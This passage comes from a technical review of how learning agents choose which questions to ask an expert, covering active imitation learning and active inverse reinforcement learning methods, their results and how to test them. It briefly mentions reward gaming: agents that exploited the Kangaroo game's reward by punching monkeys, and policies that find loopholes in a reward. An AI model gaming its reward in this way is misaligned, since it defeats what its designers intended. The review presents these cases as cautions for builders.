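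EnsembleDAgger makes training safer, but the expert still has to supply an action at every step so that the learner can compare it with its own, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) also explains. Menda and colleagues suggest that this comparison is needed only when the learner's variance is low, but when the variance is high, the expert has to act anyway. Dropping the comparison and keeping only the limit on variance could save queries.

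ThriftyDAgger, from 2022, lets the builder set a target for the share of steps on which the expert intervenes. It sets its thresholds on ensemble disagreement by percentile and adds a Q-network to estimate safety, so it needs some signal of success or failure. The target is not a hard limit, although *When and What to Teach* describes it as an explicit intervention budget. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, ran ThriftyDAgger on several simulated robots. With a target of 10% over 15,000 steps, it made about 1,520 queries, close to the intended 1,500. With a target of 40% over 2,000 steps on another task, it made about 1,290 instead of 800. A builder with a fixed query budget B therefore still has to count the queries and stop at B.

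### Asking about states far from any known one

In December 2025, Firouzkouhi and colleagues introduced CRSAIL, which relies entirely on a distance test like the one in confidence-based autonomy. Its score s_K(x) is the distance from a state x to the K-th nearest state that the expert has labelled. If the labelled states lie at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 on a line and K = 2, a state at 2.5 scores 0.5 and a state at 9 scores 5, because its second-nearest labelled state is at 4. With K = 1, the state at 9 would score only 1, and the single labelled state at 10 would make the area around it seem familiar.

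The learner asks about every state whose score exceeds a threshold R. It sets R by conformal prediction, a way of choosing cut-offs from a sample of earlier scores:

1. The learner clones a first policy from some initial demonstrations.
2. It runs this policy and computes the scores of the N states it visits, which requires no queries.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets R to the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

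The builder chooses α, the intended share of states the learner will ask about. With N = 999 and α = 0.93, R is the 70th lowest score, so 929 of the 999 states score above it.

The actual share is much lower. At α = 0.93, the learner queried the expert on about 28% of the states it visited in a task where a robot arm pushes an object, and on about 3.4% in one where a cart balances a double pendulum. The statistical guarantee assumes that new states resemble the sample, which stops being true as the learner improves and the expert labels more states. Firouzkouhi and colleagues want the resulting decline in queries, and they found that recalculating R during training largely removed it by keeping the query rate steady. So α is useful for adjusting how often the learner asks, but a builder cannot convert it into a number of questions. The algorithm also accepts a hard budget B, which the researchers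 left unlimited in their tests.

In the pushing task, α = 0.5 led to only about 170 queries, but 9 of 25 runs never matched the expert. Every run matched the expert when α was 0.91 or higher. Changing K between 1 and 9 made little difference.

A CRSAIL learner, like an agent that ranks the states of a finished rollout, queries the expert only after the episode ends, which is too late to prevent a crash. It may also query near-duplicates. If a robot spends 50 steps in a new region, all 50 states can score above R, and the expert labels every one. Adding the labels one at a time and recomputing the distances after each would avoid most of these redundant queries, since with K = 5 about five labels are enough that the other states in a small region no longer score above R.

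### CRSAIL's results

Firouzkouhi and colleagues compared four methods on three tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, including Hopper, in which a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning. Each method had 25 runs per task, starting with 1,000 to 20,000 demonstrated steps, and the table averages the results over the different starting amounts. The first number in each cell is how many queries a learner made before it reached 95% of the expert's reward, and the second is how many it made over all of training.

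| Method | Double pendulum | Pusher | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 2,322 / 15,554 | 488 / 2,000 | 3,714 / 10,194 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 796 / 1,557 | 298 / 1,083 | 2,129 / 8,790 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 364 / 1,519 | 884 / 1,291 | 1,505 / 2,816 |
| CRSAIL | 252 / 545 | 219 / 565 | 2,338 / 3,738 |

The reported reduction of up to 96% in expert queries compares CRSAIL's total queries with DAgger's on the double pendulum. Much of it comes from CRSAIL's valuable ability to stop querying, since DAgger kept requesting labels for every state long after it had matched the expert. The reduction was 89% when counting only the queries made before each learner matched the expert. Compared with ThriftyDAgger, the best earlier method on that task, CRSAIL made 65% fewer queries in total and 31% fewer before matching the expert.

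On Hopper, CRSAIL made about a third more queries than ThriftyDAgger in total, and 55% more before matching the expert. The Hopper expert usually falls after a few hops, so its demonstrations include both good states and states from which it can't recover. A state's distance from the demonstrations is therefore a weaker sign of whether the learner needs help.

ThriftyDAgger was less reliable than CRSAIL, though. It matched the expert in 17 of 25 runs on Pusher and 22 of 25 on each of the other tasks, while CRSAIL failed once in 75 runs. The first number in each cell excludes failed runs, which makes the methods that failed most look better than they were. The counts for EnsembleDAgger presumably also exclude the expert's actions that the learner used only for comparison.

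None of the query counts include the initial demonstrations. A CRSAIL learner that made 164 queries to master the double pendulum had already received 1,000 demonstrated steps. The researchers also used the task's reward to determine when a learner had matched its expert, a check that is unavailable in imitation learning without a reward.

### How few questions can be enough

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves limits on both the number of questions and the resulting loss. It assumes a noisy expert who chooses each action with some probability. The learner tries to match the expert's most likely action in every state. The margin of a state is the probability of that action minus the probability of the next most likely one.

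A large margin makes the best action easy to identify. If an expert says "left" 80% of the time and "right" 20%, the margin is 0.6, and a majority of seven independent answers is correct at least 95% of the time. If the split is 55% to 45%, the margin is 0.1, and reaching the same reliability takes about 270 answers. The number of answers needed grows roughly with 1/margin².

Their algorithm, RAVIOLI, does not need this many answers about every state, because it fits a model that generalises from one state to others. At each step it works as follows:

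1. The learner takes the action that its current model considers most likely.
2. It considers all the models that still fit the expert's earlier answers and finds the largest difference Δ between their predictions for this state and its own.
3. It asks the expert if its own estimate of the margin is at most 2Δ. (This is for models that predict probabilities directly. Other models add a constant.)

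Suppose the model gives "left" a probability of 0.8 and "right" 0.2, a margin of 0.6. If Δ is 0.1, the margin is above 2Δ, so every plausible model gives "left" the higher probability and the learner does not query the expert. If Δ is 0.35, the margin is below 2Δ, so a plausible model might give "right" the higher probability and the learner queries the expert.

Let H be the number of steps in an episode. For any margin ε, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the two limits are:

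Regret ≤ H · Σ T_ε + (H/ε²) · Σ R

Queries ≤ H · Σ T_ε + (H/ε²) · Σ (R · E)

Regret is the total reward lost compared with the noiseless expert, and each sum runs over the H steps. T_ε counts the episodes in which the noiseless expert would face a margin of ε or less at that step. R measures how hard the expert's behaviour is to predict, and is at most about log M when there are M models to choose from. E is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest list of states in which the expert's answer at each state can still be surprising given the answers at all earlier states. For models that are linear in d features, E is about d.

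If the margin is always above ε, T_ε is zero and both limits grow at most logarithmically with the number of episodes. With H = 10, ε = 0.5, R = 5 and E = 3, the limit is 6,000 queries. DAgger would make 10,000 queries in 1,000 such episodes and a million in 100,000, while RAVIOLI's limit would stay at about 6,000. If the margin were 0.1, the limit would rise to 150,000. The proof shows why a learner can eventually stop asking, but it is little help when the budget is only five queries.

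The margin matters only in states the noiseless expert would visit. This is realistic for a driver who is sure what to do in ordinary traffic but not in a skid. Earlier guarantees for DAgger would require the driver to be sure in every state the learner reaches.

Being able to ask also matters much more when the expert is noisy. Sekhari and colleagues prove that on some tasks, the number of recorded demonstrations needed grows exponentially with H, even though the expert always has a clear preference. Suppose an expert picks the right one of two actions 62.5% of the time at each step, and a single wrong action makes the goal unreachable. Only about one demonstration in 12,000 has no wrong action in 20 steps. A learner that can ask follows its own best guess instead, and asks the expert when it gets stuck.

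In a test on the cart and pole, RAVIOLI learned more slowly than DAgger but reached a similar return with far fewer queries. The test used a small neural network and an approximation of Δ, so the proof does not strictly cover it.

### What fails with human experts

Sekhari and colleagues' proof treats every answer as independent evidence, as policy shaping does. But a person asked the same question seven times will probably give the same answer each time, right or wrong.

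The proof also assumes that the expert's most likely action is the one worth learning. If a driver brakes too late 80% of the time, late braking has a large margin, and RAVIOLI will learn it quickly. The expert in the proof follows one fixed rule throughout, whereas people get tired, improve with practice and change their minds. The learner must also know in advance a class of models that contains the expert's rule, and nobody can check whether a class meets this condition when the expert is a person.

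Sekhari and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm needs to know the number of episodes beforehand, and that finding all the models that still fit is too slow for anything much more complex than linear functions.

CRSAIL makes fewer assumptions about the expert, but it requires exact actions. A trained program can report the force on each of a robot arm's seven joints, while a person would have to demonstrate the movement. Once CRSAIL has enough labels near a state, it never queries there again, even if those labels contradict each other. A system that learns from people should probably also check for conflicting labels, as confidence-based autonomy does with its ambiguous states.

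### Choosing between imitation and advice

An imitation learner that copies its expert perfectly will perform exactly as well as the expert. Zhang and Cho acknowledge this limit and suggest using reinforcement learning afterwards to exceed it. Learning from several experts can also raise the limit. Sekhari and colleagues created experts that could each balance the pole in only one part of the track, and a learner that followed the most confident expert did better than any single one. However, it still needed at least one expert to supply the right action in each part of the track. A learner that receives a reward can discover actions that no expert suggested, as the Pac-Man students did when they outscored their teachers.

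An imitation learner also cannot distinguish a serious mistake from a harmless one. Training penalizes it for choosing a different empty lane from the expert just as it does for failing to brake for a pedestrian, so with five queries left, it has no reason to query the pedestrian case first. Once its Q-values are reasonably accurate, a learner with a reward can compare them and query the expert where the wrong choice would lose the most reward.

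But a reward can encourage the wrong behavior, as it did for the agents that scored over 14,000 in Kangaroo by punching monkeys on the ground floor. A learner that copied a competent player would have climbed the ladders, even without learning the purpose of climbing.

Imitation is therefore the better choice when the expert performs the task well, nobody can write down a reward that captures it, and failures during practice would be damaging. The expert must also be able to answer many questions, since even balancing a pole took 30 queries with a good selection rule, so the expert is often a slow or compute-intensive program instead of a person.

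Advice is better when the reward is reliable, the agent can practice extensively, and the expert either is not very skilled or can answer only a few questions. With so few answers, the agent has to learn most of the task from its own experience, which requires a reward.

If the reward is roughly right but incomplete, a builder can start with imitation and switch to the reward once the policy is competent. Starting from sensible behaviour makes the policy less likely to stumble on a loophole in the reward early in training. It may still find one later, so the builder should keep measuring both the score and progress in the task itself, such as the floors an agent reaches.

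## Asking when the reward is unknown: active inverse reinforcement learning

An imitation learner copies the expert's actions without learning the reward behind them, so it can't work out a new route if someone moves the goal or blocks a road. A learner that uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the expert's reward and can use it to plan the new route. In active IRL, the learner also chooses the states in which the expert demonstrates what to do.

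### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Suppose a person teaches a robot to set a table by placing a vase in the middle. The person may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table or above a cup, as Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) point out in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Repeating the demonstration with the cup in the same place won't show which one the person wants, but a demonstration with the cup moved might.

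Some ambiguity about the reward remains even if the learner knows what the expert would do in every state. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good, so it fits any behaviour. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this ambiguity, which no question can remove, from ignorance of what the expert would do in states without demonstrations.

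Different rewards can lead to the same actions, so the learner can be uncertain about the reward without being uncertain about the policy. It should therefore ask about states where the plausible rewards lead to different actions.

### From uncertain rewards to a question

Lopes and colleagues built the first active learning method for IRL on this idea. The learner knows how the environment works, and it assumes that the expert picks better actions more often:

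P(a|s, r) = exp(η · Q_r(s, a)) / Σ exp(η · Q_r(s, b))

Here Q_r(s, a) is the Q-value under the best policy for reward r, the sum runs over all actions b, and η measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. The learner then chooses its questions as follows:

1. It gives every possible reward a starting probability and multiplies that by the probability of each demonstrated action under the reward. Rescaling the results gives the posterior, the learner's updated beliefs about the reward.
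2. It draws a sample of rewards from the posterior and works out the policy that each one implies.
3. For each action in each state, it sorts the sampled policies into K equal bins according to the probability they give that action.
4. It calculates how widely the policies spread over the bins, averaged over the actions:

   H(s) = −(1/|A|) · Σ Σ μ(k) · log μ(k)

   where μ(k) is the share of policies in bin k, and the sums run over actions and bins.
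5. It asks about the state with the widest spread, adds the answer to the demonstrations and starts again.

Suppose there are two actions, left and right. In a state where every sampled reward implies a 50% chance of going left, all the policies fall into the same bin and the spread is zero. In a state where half the sampled rewards imply a 90% chance of going left and the other half imply 10%, the spread is 0.69. The entropy of the average policy is 0.69 in both states.

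In a simple test, the learner had to find the peak of a curve on a line of 21 positions. The initial demonstrations covered three positions at each end, which left 16 places where the correct move could switch from right to left. The learner asked about positions 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 and then had the right policy everywhere. Halving the remaining possibilities with each question would also take four questions.

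Results in grid worlds depended on how much one state revealed about the others. In a grid of 225 cells where only the position of the goal was unknown, the learner needed about a third as many demonstrated actions as with random questions. In a grid of 100 cells that each had a separate unknown reward, choosing the questions had no clear benefit, because an answer about one cell gave almost no information about the rest and the learner had to ask about nearly every cell. A builder using active IRL with a small query budget should therefore describe the reward with a few parameters.

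The method also takes a lot of computation, because the learner must solve a complete planning problem for every reward it considers. With 100 states, it had to solve about 12,000. Lopes and colleagues reduced this to about 70 by finding the most likely reward and sampling only near it, but this approach can miss a very different reward that fits equally well.

### Halving the candidates

In the line example, each answer ruled out a large share of the possibilities. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this the aim of every question. Their learner starts with a list of candidate rewards and a probability for each. In each state, it scores an action by adding up the probabilities of the rewards under which that action is best. It mainly asks about the state where the highest score is lowest.

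Suppose three candidate reward functions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In one state, left is the best action under the first candidate and right is best under the other two, so each action has a 0.5 probability of being best. In another state, right is best only under the third candidate, so left has a probability of 0.8 and right 0.2. The learner asks about the first state. If the expert answers "left" and is right 90% of the time, the probability of the first candidate rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

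Melo and Lopes proved that the learner will identify the correct reward with probability at least 1 − δ after

(1/λ) · log(M/δ)

questions, where M is the number of candidates. The rate λ depends on how often the expert errs and on how evenly the available questions can divide the candidates. Suppose there are two actions, the expert is wrong 10% of the time, and the learner cautiously assumes 25%. In the best case λ is 0.1, so 500 candidates and a 5% risk of failure require 93 questions. A million candidates require only 169.

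The proof requires each candidate reward to recommend exactly one action per state. It also requires that any two states can be linked by a chain in which only one candidate changes its recommendation at each step. This second condition can't be met if the list contains a reward for every possible policy, which matches the poor result with a separate reward for each cell. The learner must also overestimate the expert's error rate, because if its estimate is exactly right, λ is zero and the limit becomes infinite. The experiments used the exact rate, so the proof doesn't cover them.

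The method still worked well in those experiments. With 500 candidate rewards, the learner found the correct one after about 10 answers in a driving task with 16,875 states, and after about 20 in a maze with 900 states. The candidates always included the correct reward, which a builder can't guarantee in practice. On small random tasks, the method did about as well as the value calculation of Cohn and colleagues, with far less computation.

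### What a wrong guess would cost

An evenly split vote doesn't show whether the choice matters. Brown and colleagues therefore measure how much the learner's current policy could lose. The policy is the best one for the most likely reward. For each reward sampled from the posterior, the loss from a state is

loss(s, r) = V*_r(s) − V^π_r(s)

where V*_r is the value of the best policy for that reward and V^π_r is the value of the current policy. The learner sorts the losses and takes a high percentile, such as the 95th. This is the value-at-risk, and the learner asks about the state where it is highest.

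Suppose the learner samples 100 rewards. In one state, its policy loses 1 under half of them, and in another it loses 30 under ten of them. The values-at-risk, taken at the 95th percentile, are 1 and 30, so the learner asks about the second state, although the rewards are more evenly split in the first. But if the policy lost 30 under only four of the 100 rewards, the value-at-risk would be zero and the learner would overlook the possible loss.

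The learner can also use value-at-risk to decide when to stop asking. Once the highest value-at-risk falls below a limit set by the builder, such as 5% of the best possible return, the learner can leave the rest of its budget unused. Lopes and colleagues' measure has no such natural limit, because the same spread can do no harm in one task and a lot of harm in another.

In grid worlds of 64 cells, the policy improved faster with this rule than with either random questions or the 2009 method. In a sparser world with barriers, random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as this rule to bring the worst loss close to zero. In the table-setting task, the robot considered 50 random arrangements and asked for a demonstration in the one with the highest value-at-risk. Over 100 simulated trials, it placed vases and spoons more accurately than it did with random questions. Brown and colleagues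 then used the learned rewards on a real robot with new table arrangements.

The rule also works when the expert only judges the robot's behaviour. The robot acts from the riskiest state, and the expert marks which parts were good. Choosing each question took 0.01 seconds, compared with 866 seconds for an earlier method based on information gain. The robot learned more from each question with the earlier method, so that method may be better when the expert's time is scarce and the robot can wait.

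### Learning the environment at the same time

These methods assume that the learner knows the environment's transitions and can ask about any state. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) drops both assumptions. In its example, an expert recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. The expert may prefer carrots, or the treasure may be almost impossible to reach, and the learner can find out which only by exploring the paths.

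Their algorithm, AceIRL, keeps a set of all rewards that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. Errors in this set come from two sources, the learner's estimate of what the expert does and its estimate of where actions lead. The uncertainty about the reward of an action at step h is at most

C(s, a) = (H − h) · R_max · min(1, 2√(2ℓ/n))

where H is the length of an episode, R_max is the largest possible reward, n is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state at that step, and ℓ grows slowly with n. Quadrupling n roughly halves the uncertainty once n is large.

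In the simpler version of AceIRL, the learner treats C as a temporary reward and plans a route that collects as much of it as possible. This leads it to states it knows little about, even if they are many steps away. The full version also estimates how much a visit would reduce uncertainty, and ignores routes that are clearly bad under every plausible reward. In simulations, AceIRL did significantly better than simpler exploration methods.

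The number of steps it needs is at most about H⁵ · R_max² · |S| · |A| / ε², ignoring constants and logarithms, where ε is the permitted error. Querying any state directly would not improve this worst case. For 100 states, four actions, 10-step episodes with rewards of at most 1, and an error of 1, the formula gives 40 million steps. The expert supplies an action at every step, so the guarantee is of little use when a human expert can answer only a fixed number of queries.

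### Information about mistakes

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows that earlier rules can pick the wrong question, because the spread of policies can be wide even when the learner already knows the best action. Suppose the learner knows which of two actions is better, but not whether its lead is 0.5 or 3. With η = 1, the expert takes the better action 62% of the time if the lead is 0.5 and 95% if it is 3. If the learner sorts these probabilities into ten bins, it finds a spread of 0.69, although no answer could change its choice of action.

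(The example in the paper is less convincing. There the best action is so far ahead that the expert takes it more than 99.9% of the time in both cases. Lopes and colleagues' bins would treat these probabilities as equal, and the learner would correctly ask about the other state.)

Choosing queries by value-at-risk can lead the learner to ask about a state too early in the task. Suppose one action in the first state earns +2 and the other −2, and both lead to a second state, where one action earns +10 and the other −10. The learner doesn't know which action is which in either state. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bad policy can lose 22 from the first state and 20 from the second, so the learner asks about the first. If it is equally likely to start in either state, the answer reduces its expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5. Asking about the second state would have reduced it to 1.

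Kweon and colleagues proposed a third rule in 2023, in which the learner requests whole demonstrations from places where it finds the expert's actions hard to predict. The rule failed in a small grid with a "jail" that no action can leave and where the expert acts at random. The learner requested every demonstration from the jail and learned nothing. An agent that relies on policy entropy, as RAEL does, could also query such a place repeatedly.

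Bajgar and colleagues instead aim for a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC). This means that, given everything the learner has seen, the probability of losing ε or more compared with the best policy is at most δ. Their rule, PAC-EIG, works as follows:

1. The learner samples possible Q-values from its posterior.
2. Under each sample, it compares its chosen action in every state with each alternative. It labels its choice "correct" if the alternative is no better, "approximately correct" if the alternative is better by less than ε(1 − γ), and "not correct" otherwise.
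3. It simulates the expert's answers from each possible starting state.
4. It asks for a demonstration from the state where the answer should reveal the most about the labels.

The factor 1 − γ accounts for small losses adding up over many steps. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the learner may lose up to 0.1 at each step, because 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1.

Suppose the learner's choice in one state is equally likely to be correct or clearly wrong, and the expert picks the better of two actions 90% of the time. One answer about that state yields 0.53 bits of information. If the expert were right only 55% of the time, it would yield 0.007 bits. An answer yields nothing if the two actions are equally good or the learner already knows which is best, unless it helps with decisions in other states.

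Bajgar and colleagues tested their rules on 16 random versions of each of three grid worlds. In the grid with the jail, learners found the best policy within 10 demonstrations in every run. In a 100-cell grid with only two starting positions, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached zero loss by the 50th answer and did much better than the alternatives. Without the weighting, PAC-EIG was no better than value-at-risk. In a 64-cell grid where the learner could start anywhere, value-at-risk again roughly matched the new rules. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from asking about frequently visited states, which also helped Judah and colleagues' imitation learner.

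The theoretical upper bound on the number of questions is very loose. It is about 1.5 trillion for 100 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, an expert with η = 4, and ε = δ = 0.1. Bajgar and colleagues describe their guarantee as the first for active IRL with an imperfect expert, but Melo and Lopes had proved one in 2013. The newer proof doesn't require a short list of candidate rewards, and it bounds the policy's loss directly.

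*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by the same group, found that a whole demonstration was more useful than an answer about one state, but less useful than answers about as many separately chosen states as the demonstration had steps. Demonstrations averaged 8.8 steps, so asking for them makes sense if the expert can give one in less time than it takes to answer roughly nine separate questions.

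### Combining demonstrations with advice

In all these methods, the expert shows what to do. Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues (2013), in *Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice*, also let the expert say which actions to prefer and which to avoid. They look for a reward that fits both kinds of information by solving a linear program, a standard type of problem in which both the goal and the constraints are weighted sums. The program maximises

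−Σ |r(s)| + λ_t · Σ ξᵢ + λ_a · Σ ζⱼ

subject to these constraints:

- In every state i, Q(i, demonstrated action) − Q(i, any other action) ≥ ξᵢ.
- In every state j with advice, Q(j, preferred action) − Q(j, avoided action) ≥ ζⱼ + δⱼ.
- Every ζⱼ is at least zero, and no reward is larger than r_max in either direction.

The first term favours simple rewards that are zero in most states. The slack variables ξᵢ and ζⱼ measure the margins by which the demonstrated and preferred actions beat the alternatives, and λ_t and λ_a weight these margins. Because ξᵢ may be negative, the program can return a reward that contradicts a demonstration, with a penalty of λ_t per unit of violation. The builder uses δⱼ to make a piece of advice stricter or looser.

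Suppose a demonstrator goes left in a state with two actions, while the advice is to prefer right. Let d be the lead of right over left. With δ = 0, the demonstration contributes −λ_t · d and the advice contributes λ_a · d. If λ_a is larger, the program makes d as large as it can. If λ_t is larger, a negative d would score better, but ζ can't go below zero, so the two actions tie. The demonstration can cancel the advice, but it can't make left win. With δ = −2, left could win by up to 2. The advice is a soft constraint only if δ is negative or the builder removes the lower limit on ζ, a change Kunapuli and colleagues suggest for conflicting advice.

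The constraints are linear because the Q-values are calculated as if the learner will follow the demonstrator after the current action. This speeds up the calculation but can undervalue good advice. If the expert recommends a turn that helps only when followed by good driving, and the demonstrator drives badly, there may be no sensible reward that makes the turn look worthwhile.

Advice made a large difference when demonstrations were poor. In one test, the demonstrator moved at random through a grid of 100 cells. With demonstrations alone, the learned reward was zero everywhere, but adding advice about nine cells on the diagonal produced a reward that led towards the goal. Advice was also very useful for states that the demonstrator never visited, such as those next to a danger. Leaving out 10% of the advice did less harm than making 10% of it wrong.

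However, the expert had to decide in advance what to say, and gave one piece of advice per state. That took 45 pieces of advice for a traffic task with 256 states. Experts who don't know what is difficult for the learner may also spend time giving advice that the demonstrations already cover.

### ADVISE: one answer for a cluster of states

Odom and Natarajan addressed both problems in 2016 with ADVISE, in which the learner asks about groups of similar states. It works as follows:

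1. The learner solves the linear program using only the demonstrations and finds a policy for the resulting reward.
2. It groups states where the demonstrator behaved similarly. It uses k-means, a standard method that assigns each state to the nearest of k group averages.
3. It gives each state an uncertainty score, U(s) = w · F(s) + (1 − w) · G(s). F is the entropy of the demonstrator's actions, G is the entropy of the learned policy, and w is a weight between 0 and 1.
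4. It combines these scores for each cluster and shows the expert the cluster with the highest result.
5. The expert names preferred and avoided actions for the whole cluster. The learner adds the advice to the linear program, solves it again and repeats the process from the third step until the budget runs out.

The learner needs F because a learned policy can look certain in states with few or contradictory demonstrations. The learner adds one imaginary demonstration of each action to every state, so F is at its maximum in states the demonstrator never visited. With two actions, F is 0.69 in an unvisited state and 0.45 in a state where the demonstrator went left nine times and right once.

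The paper's definition averages the scores over a cluster, but its algorithm sums them. Summing probably suits a small budget better because it favours large clusters, whereas averaging favours small clusters of very uncertain states.

Clustering by behaviour relies on demonstrators making the same mistake in similar situations. A driver who rolls through one stop sign will probably roll through others, and a single answer can correct all of these mistakes. But if a demonstrator goes up in ten states, correctly in seven and by mistake in three, all ten can end up in the same cluster. The expert's best single answer, "up", then leaves the three mistakes in place. The learner is also less likely to ask about a state with a consistent mistake than about one with mixed demonstrations, because consistent choices have low entropy. If the demonstrator chose the wrong one of two actions all ten times,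 F is only 0.29.

Odom and Natarajan tested ADVISE in four domains, running 100 trials in each of the three simulated ones. Cluster quality is the share of states whose best action matches the most common best action in their cluster.

| Domain | Task | Measure | Cluster quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wumpus World | Cross a 25-cell grid with obstacles | Goals reached | 94.2% |
| Sailing | Cross a 25-cell lake in changing wind | Docks reached | 91.3% |
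| Traffic | Control signals at two intersections | Waiting time | 69.6% |
| Drone | Fly through three waypoints in order | Flights completed | Not reported |

In the three simulated domains, the researchers compared ADVISE with demonstrations alone, advice about single uncertain states and advice about randomly chosen states. ADVISE did best in all three and improved after fewer questions, with the clearest advantage in sailing and traffic. The drone's controls were imprecise, and 40% of its demonstrated actions were wrong. Demonstrations alone did not produce a reasonable policy for the drone, but clustered advice made its flights more reliable. The researchers did not test single-state or random advice on the drone.

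The traffic result is surprising, because about 78 of the 256 states were in clusters where most other states needed a different action. The benefit of correct advice about many states evidently outweighed the harm of incorrect advice about fewer. But when the researchers started with perfect clusters in Wumpus World and sailing and moved more and more states into the wrong ones, performance fell steadily.

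These results show that an answer about many states helps the learner more than an answer about one. The random baseline asked about single states, so the results don't show that the learner chose the right clusters. A comparison with randomly chosen clusters would have separated the benefit of asking about clusters from the benefit of choosing them well.

The experts were also simulated and always correct. For each cluster, they recommended the actions that were best in the largest number of its states. A person would have to look through the states, notice what they had in common and decide which exceptions to ignore. With the traffic clusters, even a careful expert might find no good answer. RAEL avoids this difficulty by having the expert choose the group of states, with a condition such as "oxygen low".

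Anyone using ADVISE should check the weights in the linear program. Odom and Natarajan gave demonstrations a weight of 1,000 and advice a weight of 500. In the two-action example with δ = 0, those weights produce a tie, although the rewards of neighbouring states may break it in a full task. Users should also exclude clusters that already have advice, because the demonstrator's entropy never changes.

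### Inferring a reward or taking advice

The main advantage of an inferred reward is that it can carry over to new environments. A robot that has learned to keep vases away from the edge can plan where to put one on a table it has never seen. A rule such as "move the vase left" applies only where its condition still makes sense, so the expert would have to write new rules for a very different table.

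This advantage depends on inferring the right reward. If a driver always brakes too late, an IRL learner may conclude that late braking is desirable and do it on every new road. The learner also needs to know η, which describes how reliably the expert chooses the better action. Suppose an expert takes the better of two actions 73% of the time. If η = 1, that action is worth 1 more than the other, but if η = 4, it is worth only 0.25 more. If the learner knows that reaching the goal is worth 100, the wrong η will make it misjudge how large a detour is worthwhile. Bajgar and colleagues assume that the learner knows η, which is realistic for a simulated expert but not for a person.

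IRL also requires far more computation per question. After each answer, the learner has to update its beliefs and plan again, often for hundreds of possible reward functions, and most methods need a model of the environment to do this. An agent that takes direct advice can store the answer and continue training, without a model of the environment or of how the expert chooses.

However, direct advice does not change the reward the agent is given. If that reward is wrong, an agent that treats advice as a soft constraint will eventually drop good advice as well as bad.

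If the reward is reliable, direct advice is therefore the better use of a small query budget. IRL makes more sense when nobody can write down a good reward, the task will change, and a few parameters can describe what the expert wants.

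## Testing whether the questions helped

An agent that asks five questions and then performs well may have succeeded because of the answers, its own practice or luck. Even if the answers helped, answers about five random states might have helped just as much. A builder can tell these explanations apart by training several agents that differ only in the advice they receive.

### What to compare

| Compare the agent with one that | to find out whether |
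|---|---|
| receives no advice | the answers help at all |
| asks about random states at the same points in training | the choice of states helps |
| asks at every step until the budget is gone | it helps to spread the questions out |
| asks at every step, without a budget | more advice would help or do harm |
| receives the first agent's answers before training | it matters when the answers arrive |

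In what Ilhan and colleagues call "early advising", the agent asks at every step until the budget is gone. In their "random advising", the agent tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to ask, which doesn't spread the questions far. With a budget of 5,000, the agent runs out after about 10,000 steps, a tenth of the training in their grid world. To test only the choice of states, the random agent should ask the same number of questions as the agent under test, at the same times, about random states from its own recent episodes. This comparison is missing for RAEL.

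For the last comparison, the builder records the answers from a finished run and gives them to a new agent before its first episode. Both agents get the same advice, so any difference between them must come from when they get it.

The builder should measure return in separate test episodes with advice and exploration switched off, as Ilhan and colleagues did. Otherwise, the expert's advice may account for part of the return. Every agent should also get the same amount of tuning. An uncertainty threshold tuned over dozens of trial runs has an unfair advantage over a random rule, and those runs also use up expert answers.

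A useful test also includes a task the agent can master alone, where a good method should ask almost no questions. The language-model gate in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* made about 90 calls on a task that its learner had already solved.

A human expert may not have time to answer a new set of questions for every agent. If the task has only a few dozen common states, the builder can collect one answer for each state and replay it in every run.

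### A worked example

The following table uses invented numbers. Each agent has 20 training runs, and all but the one that always asks have a budget of five questions. The margins are standard errors.

| Agent | Answers received | Test return |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | 40 ± 2 |
| Uncertain states | 5 | 61 ± 2 |
| Random states, same times | 5 | 60 ± 2 |
| Early advising | 5 | 52 ± 2 |
| Always asking | 12,000 | 55 ± 2 |
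| Same answers, before training | 5 | 60 ± 2 |

The standard error of the difference between any two agents is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8. Advice about uncertain states raised the return by 21, more than seven standard errors, so it clearly helped. Asking about uncertain states instead of random ones added only 1, with a 95% interval from about −4.5 to 6.5. Choosing uncertain states could therefore account for at most about a third of the benefit, and perhaps none.

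Early advising was 9 points behind, probably because the agent asked its five questions on five consecutive steps, so they were nearly the same question. Getting the answers early doesn't explain the gap, because the agent in the last row also had all its answers from the start and scored 60.

The agent that always asked received 12,000 answers but did worse than the agents that received five well-spaced ones. It may have practiced too little with its own policy, as seems to have happened with the largest budget in the CARLA driving tests.

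With these results, a builder could drop the uncertainty measure and ask about random states from different episodes.

Small differences require many more runs than large ones. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% level, each agent needs about

n = 2 · (2.8 · σ/d)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Here σ is 8.9, so three or four runs are enough to detect a difference of 21, but a difference of 5 requires 50 runs and a difference of 1 requires about 1,250. This is probably why so many studies show that advice helps without settling whether the choice of states does.

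Making many comparisons also produces false positives. The paper on the language-model gate reports that, with the smaller adviser, the gate's advantage over random timing survived a Holm correction for 20 comparisons. But the confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.04, and the correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0025, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

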